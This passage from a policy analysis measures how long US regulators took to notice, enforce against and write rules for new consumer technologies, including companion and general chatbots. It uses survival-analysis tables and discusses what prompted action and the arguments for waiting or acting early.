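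Eight days later, the company named a buyer that had bid more than $32 million for the platform. The buyer would receive adults' chats but not minors' accounts or data, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The states may have influenced the exclusion of minors' data, but the company gave no reason for it.

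### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots, according to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025). The FTC asked how the companies test the safety of chatbots that act as companions, how they limit harm to children, and what they tell users and parents. Holyoak had already called for such a study, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

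The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand reports from companies to study an industry, even if it does not suspect any of them of breaking the law. A 6(b) study usually ends in a published report, whereas a civil investigative demand, like the one sent to OpenAI, is part of an investigation of possible violations. The FTC can still use what it learns from a study to open a case.

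The time these studies take varies widely. The FTC ordered information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2024 and published a staff report just under a year later (FTC, 2025). Its study of data brokers took about 17 months, from 2012 to 2014. Its study of internet providers' use of personal data took about two and a half years, and its study of social media and video streaming took almost four. The FTC does not appear to have published a report on companion chatbots by early December 2026, nearly 15 months after the orders, but that is well within the range of these other studies.

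### California's SB 243 and later state laws

State laws took effect before the FTC finished its study. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 5, 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to software. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and gives minors more protection.

SB 243 covers any chatbot that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. That could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the main requirements:

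- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is not one.
- The company must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- Users the company knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is AI. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.
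- From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. There appear to have been no state enforcement actions or court judgments under the law by late 2026.

The rules for minors had an obvious gap, because they applied only when a company knew a user's age. California replaced them within nine months. Adam's Law, signed on September 10, 2026, requires companies to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Companies that admit children must also assess risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits and turn off long-term memory by default. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

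Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. Washington's law requires hourly reminders for minors and measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human. Oregon's protections apply if a company has reason to believe a user is a minor, and people can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Colorado has also passed a chatbot law, which requires companies to estimate users' ages.

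By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of these bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification, and that conflicting state laws will make compliance harder. Australia's early results partly support her view of age checks, but California's proposed standards would not let companies simply accept the age a child gives.

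### Chatbots on the milestones

Lags run from ChatGPT's release for general chatbots and from Replika's public release, in November 2017, for companions.

| Milestone | General chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | November 30, 2022 | November 2017 |
| Mass use | By March 2023 | By 2025, among American teenagers |
| First notice | March 2023 (under 4 months) | Italy: February 2, 2023 (5 years 3 months). US: by December 2024 (about 7 years) |
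| First enforcement | Italy: March 30, 2023 (4 months). FTC: September 25, 2024 (22 months) | Italy: February 2, 2023 (5 years 3 months). US: January 8, 2026 (8 years 2 months) |
| Specific rule | China: August 2023 (8½ months). EU: August 2025 (2 years 8 months). US: apparently no federal law (4 years) | New York: November 5, 2025 (8 years) |
| Standing outcome | Italy's restriction lifted and fine annulled; Rytr order withdrawn; EU rules in force | State laws in force and expanding; no reported ruling in Kentucky's suit |

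The mass-use dates come from surveys. The Pew Research Center found in March 2023 that 14 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media found in 2025 that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, broadly defined. ChatGPT reached mass use so quickly that even Italy's order did not come before it.

The FTC's enforcement date for general chatbots comes from its case over Rytr, a writing tool. The agency has apparently brought no case against the maker of a general chatbot. China's rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in China, which do not include ChatGPT. The EU date is when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

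Few people used companion apps before 2022, so measuring the response time from Replika's launch makes American regulators look slow. New York's law came just over three years after Character.AI's launch, and the first state lawsuit came about three years and four months after it.

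## How long regulators took across the cases

Across 20 American cases, the median time from first sale to a regulator's first notice was about two years, and the median time to first enforcement was about five and a half years. Rules written for the technology took much longer. About one case in ten had such a rule within five years, and half have none.

### Which cases count

A technology qualifies if Americans could first buy or use it between 1999 and 2023 and a regulator objected publicly to how the companies offering it treated consumers or to the danger it posed to them. It qualifies whether or not a rule followed. Social networks and driver-assistance software have two rows each because regulators raised two separate complaints about each, so the 20 cases cover 18 technologies.

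The dates cover only the United States, so they leave out Italy's order against ChatGPT and the EU's privacy law. The rule column covers federal rules, except for ride-hailing, the names of driver-assistance systems and companion chatbots, where states did most of the regulating. If only the year of first sale is known, the lag starts in the middle of that year, so some figures differ slightly from the rounded ones in the case histories.

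### Six shorter cases

Two companies, 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, began selling home DNA tests for disease risk in autumn 2007. New York and California sent warning letters in spring and summer 2008, according to Lucivero and Prainsack's *The lifestylisation of healthcare?* (2015). The FDA treated 23andMe's service as an unapproved medical device in its *Warning Letter* of November 22, 2013, and the company then stopped giving new customers health results. A rule for tests that tell healthy adults whether they carry a gene for certain inherited diseases took effect on October 27, 2015, according to the Federal Register (2015).

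For voice assistants, the response time is measured from June 2015, when Amazon put its Echo speaker on general sale. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017) described when the agency would tolerate recordings of children's voices made without a parent's consent. On May 31, 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The 2025 changes to the children's privacy rule made the 2017 exception binding, according to National Law Review, but the exception covers every online service that records a child's voice, so it is not counted here as a rule for voice assistants.

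Pay-later loans, which split a purchase into a few interest-free installments, have spread in the United States since the mid-2010s (Money and Pensions Service, *Buy Now, Pay Later*). California refused the lender Sezzle a license on December 30, 2019, because it had been lending without one, and settled with it the next month (American Banker, *California settles with point-of-sale lender Afterpay*). The CFPB issued an interpretation of existing credit rules for these loans in May 2024, but withdrew it a year later and has no plans to reissue it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB will not issue revised BNPL rule*, 2025). Such an interpretation is not binding by itself, so the case has no federal rule.

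Parrot's AR.Drone, an early consumer drone flown from a phone, went on sale in the United States in September 2010. The Federal Aviation Administration had published a policy on unmanned aircraft in 2007, and in June 2013 it fined a pilot $10,000 for a paid filming flight. The agency's drone registration rule took effect in December 2015. A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December.

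Loot boxes, which are paid packs of random items in video games, reached many American players through a FIFA soccer game in March 2009. The FTC's chairman promised to investigate them in November 2018, and the agency brought its first case in January 2025, a $20 million settlement with the publisher of Genshin Impact. The United States has no federal rule on them, though China has required games to disclose the odds since 2017.

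AI-generated voices became cheap and easy to make when ElevenLabs opened its cloning service in January 2023, although other firms had sold similar tools earlier. In March, the FTC warned that scammers were using cloned voices. In January 2024, robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. On February 6, state and federal officials ordered two companies to stop such calls. Two days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices in robocalls covers AI-generated voices.

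### The combined table

The rows are sorted by the specific-rule column. Numbers in parentheses are years from first sale, and a plus sign marks a censored case.

| Case | First sale | First notice | First enforcement | Specific rule | Standing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note7 | Aug 2016 | 2016 (0.1) | 2016 (0.1) | None (0.2+) | Recalled; sales ended |
| AI voices in robocalls | Jan 2023 | 2023 (0.2) | 2024 (1.1) | 2024 (1.1) | 1991 limits apply to AI |
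| Ride-hailing | Jun 2010 | 2010 (0.3) | 2010 (0.3) | 2013 (3.3) | Legal under state license |
| General chatbots | Nov 2022 | 2023 (0.3) | 2024 (1.8) | None (4.0+) | First FTC order withdrawn |
| Consumer drones | Sep 2010 | 2007 (before sale) | 2013 (2.8) | 2015 (5.3) | Registration required |
| Magnet sets | 2009 | 2011 (2.0) | 2012 (3.0) | 2015 (5.8) | Second rule in force |
| Driver assistance: names | Oct 2016 | 2022 (5.7) | 2022 (5.7) | 2023 (6.3) | Marketing changed |
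| Hoverboards | Jun 2015 | 2015 (0.5) | 2016 (1.1) | None (7.5+) | Recalls and a voluntary standard |
| Home DNA tests | Autumn 2007 | 2008 (0.5) | 2013 (6.0) | 2015 (8.0) | Rule loosened in 2017, still in force |
| Companion chatbots | Nov 2017 | 2024 (7.1) | 2026 (8.2) | 2025 (8.0) | State laws expanding |
| E-cigarettes | Early 2007 | 2009 (2.5) | 2009 (2.2) | 2016 (9.5) | Rule unevenly enforced |
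| Driver assistance: safety | Oct 2015 | 2016 (0.7) | 2023 (8.2) | None (11.1+) | Recall; remedy under review |
| Voice assistants | Jun 2015 | 2017 (2.3) | 2023 (7.9) | None (11.4+) | Settlement with Amazon |
| Pay-later loans | Mid-2010s | 2019 (4.5) | 2020 (4.5) | None (11.4+) | Federal interpretation withdrawn |
| Ticket bots | 2002 | 2016 (13.5) | 2016 (14.0) | 2016 (14.5) | Law in force, few cases |
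| Robo-advisers | 2010 | 2015 (4.9) | 2018 (8.5) | None (16.4+) | 1940 duty applies |
| Loot boxes | Mar 2009 | 2018 (9.7) | 2025 (15.8) | None (17.7+) | One FTC settlement |
| Social networks: privacy | Sep 2006 | 2010 (3.3) | 2011 (5.2) | None (20.2+) | FTC order; state penalties |
| Social networks: minors | Sep 2006 | 2021 (14.8) | 2023 (16.5) | None (20.2+) | Settlements with 48 states |
| Account aggregators | About 1999 | 2001 (1.6) | None (27.4+) | 2025 (25.5) | Rule exists; CFPB barred from enforcing it |

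The next table summarizes these lags. The last four columns give the share of cases that reached each milestone within the stated number of years.

| Milestone | Median, in years (95% interval) | Middle half, in years | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 2.2 (0.5 to 4.9) | 0.4 to 5.3 | 40% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| First enforcement | 5.5 (2.2 to 8.2) | 2.0 to 8.4 | 10% | 25% | 45% | 80% |
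| Specific rule | 14.5 (6.3 to no upper limit) | 6.3 to unknown | 0% | 5% | 11% | 45% |

The first two rows need no special method, because every case has a first notice and every case except account aggregators has an enforcement action. But half the cases in the rule row are unfinished.

### The specific-rule column, step by step

The ten cases that got a rule have a median lag of about seven years. That figure excludes the other ten, several of which have gone without a rule for more than a decade.

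The Kaplan-Meier method, introduced earlier with five made-up technologies, counts those unfinished cases for as long as they were observed. The Note7 left the market after 0.2 years, so 19 cases remain when the first rule arrives, on AI voices. The share without a rule then falls to 18/19, or 0.947. The ride-hailing rule, at 3.3 years, lowers it to 0.895. General chatbots had been on sale for only four years when the record closed, so they leave the count next, and 16 cases remain when the drone rule arrives.

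| Years from first sale | Cases under observation | Rules arriving | Share still without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19 | 1 | 0.947 |
| 3.3 | 18 | 1 | 0.895 |
| 5.3 | 16 | 1 | 0.839 |
| 5.8 | 15 | 1 | 0.783 |
| 6.3 | 14 | 1 | 0.727 |
| 8.0 | 12 | 2 | 0.606 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.545 |
| 14.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.454 |
| 25.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The median is 14.5 years, the point at which the share first drops below one half. That is about twice the median for finished cases alone. The drop to zero in the last line is not meaningful, because account aggregators were the only case observed for that long and they happened to get a rule.

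The method assumes that an unfinished case is as likely to get a rule as the others still under observation, which is doubtful here. Regulators already had a workable duty for robo-advisers and a voluntary standard for hoverboards, so they may never write a rule for either. If so, the true median is longer than 14.5 years, or does not exist because most such technologies never get a rule.

### How uncertain the figures are

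For notice and enforcement, the 95 percent interval runs from the 6th shortest lag to the 15th. If the 20 cases were a random sample, each would have an even chance of falling below the true median. Between 6 and 14 of them would then fall below it about 96 percent of the time, which puts the true median between the 6th and 15th values. The method doesn't require the lags to follow any particular distribution, which is useful when a few are very long.

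The rule column needs Greenwood's formula, which adds up

rules arriving ÷ (cases under observation × cases left without a rule)

over all the dates so far. The square root of that sum is approximately the standard error of the share, as a proportion of the share itself. By year ten the sum is 0.048, for a relative error of about 22 percent. After the usual adjustment to keep the limits between 0 and 100 percent, the estimate that 45 percent of cases get a rule within ten years has an interval of 26 to 71 percent. The five-year figure of 11 percent has an interval of 3 to 36 percent. The median's lower limit is 6.3 years, and the data are too thin to give an upper one.

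These intervals leave out the uncertainty from deciding what counts as a rule. The share without a rule stays just above one half from year 9.5 to year 14.5, so a single extra rule in that period would lower the median. Counting the exception for children's voice recordings as a rule on voice assistants would lower the median to 10 years, and counting the CFPB's withdrawn interpretation on pay-later loans instead would lower it to 9.5.

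Adding state laws lowers the median only to 13.3 years. The additions are state bans on e-cigarette sales to minors, which began in about 2010; California's privacy law, which took effect in 2020; Utah's requirement from May 2024 that some businesses disclose their use of generative AI; and Florida's restrictions on minors' social media accounts from January 2025. Counting only federal rules has a larger effect, because it removes the rules on ride-hailing, product names and companion chatbots. The share of cases with a rule within ten years then falls to 29 percent, and more than half still have no rule at 20 years.

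The FCC's ruling on AI voices is also a borderline case, because it applied an old law instead of creating a new one. But removing it leaves the median at 14.5 years, and so does counting only one complaint each for social networks and driver assistance.

### Starting the clock at mass use

Ten of the 20 cases have a usable date for when the technology reached mass use. For pay-later loans the date is 2022, when 21.2 percent of consumers with a credit record took out at least one, according to Finextra's *CFPB research reveals heavy BNPL usage among consumers with high credit scores*. Surveys put home DNA tests past the one-in-ten threshold by 2019 and smart speakers past it by the end of 2017.

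| Milestone | All 20 cases, from first sale | Ten cases, from mass use |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 2.2 years | 1.5 years *before* |
| First enforcement | 5.5 years | 1.0 year after |
| Specific rule | 14.5 years | 2.1 years after, or later |

Measured from first sale, the ten cases are not unusually fast. The median time was 2.4 years to notice and 5.6 years to enforcement. Most of the apparent delay therefore passed while relatively few people were using the product.

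The rule figure makes regulators look faster than they were. Five of the ten cases had a rule no later than 2.1 years after mass use, but the other five still have none, up to 17 years after. Most of the mass-use dates are also later than the true dates, because surveys show only that a product had passed the threshold by a certain year. The 2024 date for account aggregators is probably many years too late, which makes the 2025 rule appear to have come soon after mass use.

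The table measures response times from the point of mass use, so it also leaves out products that regulators stopped before then. The Note7, hoverboards and magnet sets never reached one in ten adults, and regulators took enforcement action against them quickly.

### The FTC's cases alone

The FTC was a main federal enforcer for seven of the technologies: ride-hailing, social-network privacy, ticket bots, general chatbots, companion chatbots, voice assistants and loot boxes. Its first enforcement came after a median of 7.9 years, and it has apparently brought no case over companion chatbots. The times ranged from 1.8 years for the Rytr case to 18.5 years for the ticket-bot case. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the median covers that entire range.

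The median time to the FTC's first notice was 4.2 years, excluding ticket bots, which have no clear date. The agency did not write a rule specifically for any of the seven technologies, although Congress wrote one for ticket bots.

These medians are longer than those for all regulators, but they do not show that the FTC is slower than its peers. The difference in enforcement is well within the margin of error, and the full table records whichever American regulator acted first, which makes the group look faster than any single agency. In ride-hailing, the FTC had no authority over licenses, so it had less reason to act in 2010.

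### Which conclusions survive

Enforcement came before a rule in 18 of the 20 cases, counting the ten that have had enforcement but no rule. The exceptions are account aggregators and companion chatbots, where New York's law took effect two months before Kentucky sued. For AI voices, enforcement came first by only two days. Doubts about first-sale dates do not affect this result.

A specific rule within five years of first sale is also rare under nearly every definition. Only AI voices and ride-hailing had one, and in both cases the regulator used powers it already held. Counting the four additional state laws would add general chatbots and e-cigarettes, bringing the total to about one case in five.

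The evidence for the exact medians is much weaker. It is reasonable to say that regulators usually first notice a technology after a few months to five years and first take enforcement action after two to eight years. For rules, "often more than ten years, and sometimes never" fits the data better than a median of 14.5 years. It is plausible that regulators usually notice a technology before mass use, but this rests on ten cases with rough dates.

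### Selection bias

Technologies become well-known regulatory cases mainly because a regulator eventually acted. The table's selection rule also requires a first notice, so the notice figures exclude harmful products that no agency ever mentioned.

The same problem affects enforcement. If the table left out five comparable technologies that had each been on sale for ten years without any enforcement, adding them would raise the median lag from 5.5 years to 7.9 and cut the share with enforcement within ten years from 80 percent to 64 percent. Nobody knows whether the number of missing cases is closer to two or fifty.

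The table also omits cases that would probably shorten its median lag to enforcement. CPSC staff negotiate many recalls of faulty gadgets that never become controversial, and a random sample of product hazards would contain far more of these. The table is a better guide to technologies whose makers dispute that anything is wrong.

Recent cases are also biased toward fast responses, because the table includes a technology only if a regulator has already objected to it. A technology released in 2023 that will draw its first objection in 2032 is not in the table yet. ChatGPT and cloned voices both drew a first notice within four months, but this may not mean that regulators have become quicker.

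### Earlier estimates

Few people have tried to measure regulators' response times across technologies. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* distinguishes regulatory *delay*, the wait for permission to use something that already works, from regulatory *lag*, the wait for a rule that responds to a new technology. It estimates the lag at more than 5 years for high-frequency trading, more than 6 for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking.

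The first two figures are given as "more than" because the lags had not ended when they were measured. High-frequency trading grew quickly from 2005, and Congress had passed no law on it by mid-2013. The SEC, however, responded within five weeks to the crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. On June 10 it published rules that halt trading in a stock after a sharp price move.

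The self-driving figure runs from 2005, when several vehicles completed a desert race organized by the Defense Department, to 2011, when Nevada passed its law on self-driving cars. Nobody could buy such a car in 2005, and Google had lobbied for the Nevada law so that it could test its own. By the notes' definitions, the gap looks more like delay than lag. The figure for hacking seems too high. People were making free calls by manipulating the phone network in the mid-1960s, about 20 years before Congress passed the main computer-crime law in 1986 and about 25 years before the first large federal crackdown in 1990.

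These three examples were chosen for their interest and have no common starting point, so they can't be used to estimate a median lag. They are consistent with the larger table, in which a specific rule commonly took at least five years. According to the notes, AI could advance for five years or more without meaningful political control. The table gives some support to that for new rules, but less for enforcement under existing law, which came within five years in nearly half the cases.

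A more systematic 2026 analysis of six AI milestones covers language models, autonomous vehicles and protein prediction in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. It records when each capability was announced, when a government first formally recognized it, and when the first binding rule took effect. The lag between announcement and recognition can be negative. The EU's lag for ChatGPT is minus 19 months because it proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The analysis treats rules not yet in effect on December 31, 2025 as censored observations.

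China was fastest on every milestone for which it had a rule. It took 8.5 months to respond to ChatGPT and 5.0 months to respond to GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The United States and Britain still had no median response time at the end of 2025, because neither had a binding rule for most of the milestones. No jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

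The analysis gives two medians for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. For the EU, it gives a range of 32.1 to 62.2 months in one place and a lower limit of 62 months in another. The 31-month figure comes from a version that combines milestones, which may explain much of the difference. China's lags for ChatGPT and GPT-4 both end with the same rules of August 2023, so treating them as separate results counts one quick response twice. With only six milestones, this can change the median substantially. China responded faster than the EU in both versions, so the ranking is more reliable than either set of numbers.

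Those lags start when a capability is announced, not when consumers can buy it, so they are not directly comparable with the ones in the combined table. The two may also differ in what they count as a rule. The analysis gives the United States a lag of 24 months for autonomous vehicles, but driver-assistance software has been on sale for 11 years without a federal rule on how it must perform.

The analysis also suggests that AI rules are arriving quickly by historical standards. It cites the 23 years from the first airplane flight to federal regulation and the 58 years from the telephone patent to the creation of the FCC. The telephone figure is misleading because Congress gave another agency power over telephone companies in 1910, 24 years before the FCC existed. Both figures also include years when hardly anyone could use the invention, while ChatGPT was open to the public from the day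 it was announced.

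## What prompted action and how it ended

In 11 of the 19 cases that led to enforcement, no injury, scandal or complaint from a rival came just before the regulator's first action, though these are the usual explanations for why regulators act. No deadline or change of leadership came just before it either.

### What came just before enforcement

| Event before first enforcement | Cases | Which |
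|---|---|---|
| Injury or death | 6 | Galaxy Note7, hoverboards, magnet sets, driver-assistance safety, companion chatbots, social networks and minors |
| Press exposure | 3 | AI voices, companion chatbots, social networks and minors |
| Complaints from established competitors | 1 | Ride-hailing |
| Court or statutory deadline | 0 | – |
| Change of leadership | 0 | – |
| None of these | 11 | Social-network privacy, voice assistants, e-cigarettes, pay-later loans, home DNA tests, drones, ticket bots, robo-advisers, loot boxes, general chatbots, driver-assistance names |

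Two cases appear twice because more than one thing prompted action. Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death also made companion chatbots a national news story. The states' cases over minors followed both alleged harm to teenagers and press reports of what Meta knew about that harm.

In the ride-hailing case, the evidence that competitors prompted action is the timing. Taxi drivers complained about UberCab, and on October 20, 2010, state and city investigators issued letters telling it to stop, reportedly handing them to its chief executive, according to *SFMTA Issues "Cease and Desist" to UberCab* (2010), a post on a taxi-trade blog. Competitors may have prompted other cases too, since they can complain to an agency privately.

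Of the 11 remaining cases, two followed advocacy groups' complaints to the FTC about Facebook's privacy settings and Amazon's recordings of children. One began when the FDA noticed NJOY's e-cigarettes at the border, and another when Sezzle applied to California for a lending license. The other seven seem to have come from the agencies' own investigations, although agencies rarely explain why they open a case.

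The loot box case comes closest to the leadership category, because the FTC announced its settlement three days before the presidency changed hands in January 2025. The investigation must have started well before then, so the handover can explain, at most, why it ended when it did.

Injury did not make enforcement faster overall. The six cases in the injury row had a median lag of 5.6 years from first sale, compared with 5.7 years for the 11 cases with no listed trigger.

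### Three explanations of speed

A regulator might move quickly because it already has the power it needs, because the harm is physical and easy to see, or because one identifiable firm is responsible. The table compares median times from first sale to first enforcement.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Median, cases that fit | Median, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator already had the power | 18 | 5.5 years | Only two cases |
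| Harm was physical and visible | 4 | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| One firm was responsible | 7 | 5.7 years | 4.5 years |

Nearly every regulator already had the power to act, so having that power cannot explain much of the variation in enforcement. The exceptions are e-cigarettes, where a court undid the FDA's import ban, and account aggregators. Among the other 18 cases, the lag ranges from 27 days to more than 16 years.

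Rules seem to come faster when an agency already has the power to write them. Five of the ten specific rules, those on AI voices, ride-hailing, drones, magnets and home DNA tests, came from agencies using existing rulemaking powers, with a median lag of 5.3 years. The other five needed a new statute and had a median lag of 9.5 years. This comparison leaves out the ten cases without a rule, and in several of those an agency had the power to write one and didn't.

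The four physical cases (the Note7, hoverboards, magnet sets and driver-assistance safety) were faster as a group, but that is a very small sample. A rank test, which compares the order of the lags, suggests chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

Hoverboards are a closer comparison because the same product had two physical hazards. CPSC's *Chairman's Hoverboard Press Statement* (2016) said that falls "could have been anticipated" but that fires were a surprise. The fires led to a recall within 13 months, but the agency was still waiting for a private organization to write a stability standard to address falls. The more dramatic hazard got the faster response, perhaps also because a battery fire is clearly the product's fault, while a fall can look like the rider's.

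Across the cases in the table, the lag was no shorter when regulators had a single firm to pursue. Seven cases fit that description: the Note7, ride-hailing in 2010, home DNA tests, voice assistants, Facebook's privacy practices and both complaints about Tesla. A single firm may still make a remedy more complete. Samsung could trace every Note7 it had sold, whereas new magnet sellers kept appearing.

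The three explanations overlap too much to separate with only 20 cases. In all four physical cases, the agency could already seek a recall, so visible injuries and a suitable power always occurred together. Only the Note7 and driver-assistance safety fit all three explanations, yet the lag was 27 days for the Note7 and more than eight years for driver assistance. The two cases differed in whether the company accepted that its product was at fault. Samsung acknowledged a battery problem within weeks. Tesla never agreed with NHTSA's analysis, and the law made its drivers responsible for watching the road.

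### Public attention and AI rules

Public attention is a fourth possible explanation. The 2026 analysis that timed government responses to six AI milestones also compared news coverage and Google searches with a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's launch, AI regulatory events rose from about two to about twelve a year. The increase coincided with the largest spike in searches and with unusually positive coverage, so fear alone is unlikely to explain it.

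The amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation once the analysis accounted for searches. Searches predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006), but coverage did not predict searches (p = 0.905). This suggests that journalists followed public interest more than they created it.

The tests could not show whether attention causes regulation or whether both rose as AI improved. Some of the later events would probably have happened anyway, since the EU had already proposed its AI Act.

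Existing law probably helps regulators respond quickly, but a government that can write new rules quickly may not need it. The analysis treats existing law as the most consistent predictor of a fast response, and Italy's order against ChatGPT fits that pattern. However, China's new rules on generative AI took effect after 258 days, while an American executive order that relied partly on an older defense statute took 334 days.

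### How the cases ended

| Standing outcome | Cases | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed on conditions, such as a license | 6 | Ride-hailing, drones, home DNA tests, e-cigarettes, companion chatbots, driver-assistance names |
| Settlement | 5 | Both social-network complaints, voice assistants, loot boxes, robo-advisers |
| Recall | 3 | Galaxy Note7, hoverboards, driver-assistance safety |
| Ban | 3 | Magnet sets, ticket bots, AI voices |
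| Rule or order blocked or withdrawn | 3 | General chatbots, pay-later loans, account aggregators |
| No action | 0 | – |

Some cases could fit in other categories. New Mexico's judgment against Meta, for instance, is not a settlement. The count for "no action" is zero because the sample includes only cases in which a regulator objected.

Regulators rarely got rid of a technology altogether. Two of the three bans cover only certain uses, such as robocalls made with AI voices without the recipient's consent. The magnet rule is broader but has exemptions. Regulators most commonly let companies keep selling if they met conditions.

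Changes of leadership helped end three cases but did not clearly start any. New leaders at the FTC and the CFPB each withdrew an earlier action, and the CFPB stopped defending its data-access rule. All the outcomes in the "blocked or withdrawn" row came after the change of administration in January 2025.

Seven of the ten specific rules have stayed in force without a court striking down or blocking them. That figure overstates how well the rules withstand legal challenges, because most of the seven never faced a serious one. Courts have ruled on four of the ten and upheld only the e-cigarette rule, in a 2019 D.C. Circuit decision. Drones and magnets have since come under rules again, but the data-access rule is still blocked.

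The courts that ruled against an agency objected to weak evidence or a lack of legal authority, and none found that the product in question was harmless. In the magnet case, part of the problem for CPSC was that enforcement had already reduced injuries. Incidents reported directly to CPSC fell from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and 2 in 2014, according to the Tenth Circuit.

### Marketing claims or the product's conduct

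Only three of the 19 first enforcement actions were mainly about what a company said: Facebook's privacy promises, robo-advisers' disclosures and Tesla's product names. Another four, on companion chatbots, social media's effects on minors, voice assistants and loot boxes, challenged both misleading claims and the product itself. Eight concerned only what a product did or how people used it. The remaining four, on ride-hailing, e-cigarettes, home DNA tests and pay-later loans, were about selling without permission.

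All seven cases that involved companies' claims came more than five years after first sale, with a median of 8.2 years, even though such cases may be easier to prove. The median for the eight cases about conduct was 2.3 years. One likely reason is that a false promise about data or investments can go unnoticed for years, unlike a fire. Regulators may also turn to deception cases when the harm itself is hard to prove, as the states did with social media.

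Stopping misleading marketing does not always remove the danger. The CPSC acted early against the marketing of magnet sets to children, but the injuries continued.

### The case for waiting

A long delay is not necessarily a mistake. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that fraud, negligence and product-liability law can already handle most new technologies, and that legislatures should rarely write laws for a particular one. He argues that lawmakers cannot know how people will use a new product, and that organized industries can shape the rules in their own favor. Rulemaking is also so slow that a narrow rule may be out of date before it takes effect. He would let companies innovate by default and have courts respond to actual injuries, one case at a time.

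One of his examples is a federal hacking law from the 1980s. It banned computer use that "exceeds authorized access", and prosecutors later argued that this covered people who broke a policy on database use. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected that reading, under which using a false name on Facebook could have been a crime.

Courts have a harder time with AI when nobody can tell which part of a system failed. Dickinson argues that judges can still presume negligence when an accident would not normally happen without it, or hold the maker liable without proof of fault. After some Toyotas accelerated unexpectedly, a court let the litigation proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug.

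State laws on delivery robots support his concern about industry influence. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) describes five such laws passed after lobbying by Starship, whose robots weighed about 40 pounds. Three of the states set an 80-pound weight limit, which excluded a heavier competitor. One Wisconsin legislator apparently chose the limit by doubling the weight of Starship's robot.

Robo-advisers are a good example of how general law can work for a new technology. The SEC applied a duty from 1940, and Schwab's clients recovered $187 million without any new rule. But the agency took eight and a half years to bring its first case, so having a suitable law did not guarantee prompt enforcement.

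Magnet sets fit his argument only at first, when CPSC's general powers worked well against a few leading distributors. Those powers worked less well once many small sellers had moved online. After the court struck down the first rule, injuries rose again "despite aggressive CPSC efforts" to recall the most dangerous magnets, as a commissioner wrote in CPSC's *New Safety Standard for Small Powerful Magnets Will Save Kids*. Lawsuits after an injury are also a weak deterrent for a seller who may soon disappear.

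### The case for acting early

The opposing view draws on the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to change while regulators wait for evidence. Chander quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's observation that those who wait assume most problems "can be solved later or by others." If that assumption is wrong, better evidence may come too late for a regulator to use.

Ride-hailing partly fits this view. California's regulator eventually set 28 requirements, including driver training (CPUC, 2013), but they left the business model intact. Uber wrote in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) that its original limousine service could continue "without change" and that UberX already had the kind of safeguards proposed for drivers using their own cars. But entrenchment is not the only explanation, because Uber was still fairly small and the agency's president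 favored the new category. London also got Uber to change its practices years later by granting it short-term licenses.

Driver-assistance software fits the entrenchment argument less well. Chander notes that Autopilot's release surprised federal regulators. More than two million cars had the software by the time of the recall, but Tesla could still update nearly all of them remotely. Software can stay easy to change long after it becomes popular, at least while its maker controls the updates. The delay still mattered, because fatal crashes happened before the update.

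### A limit on growth

A regulator could also let a technology spread gradually while it learns about the risks. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that do not know whether a technology is good or bad for society. They learn by expanding its use and by waiting. In the model, expansion cannot be reversed, and waiting delays any benefits.

The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function. The firm may also know more than the regulator.

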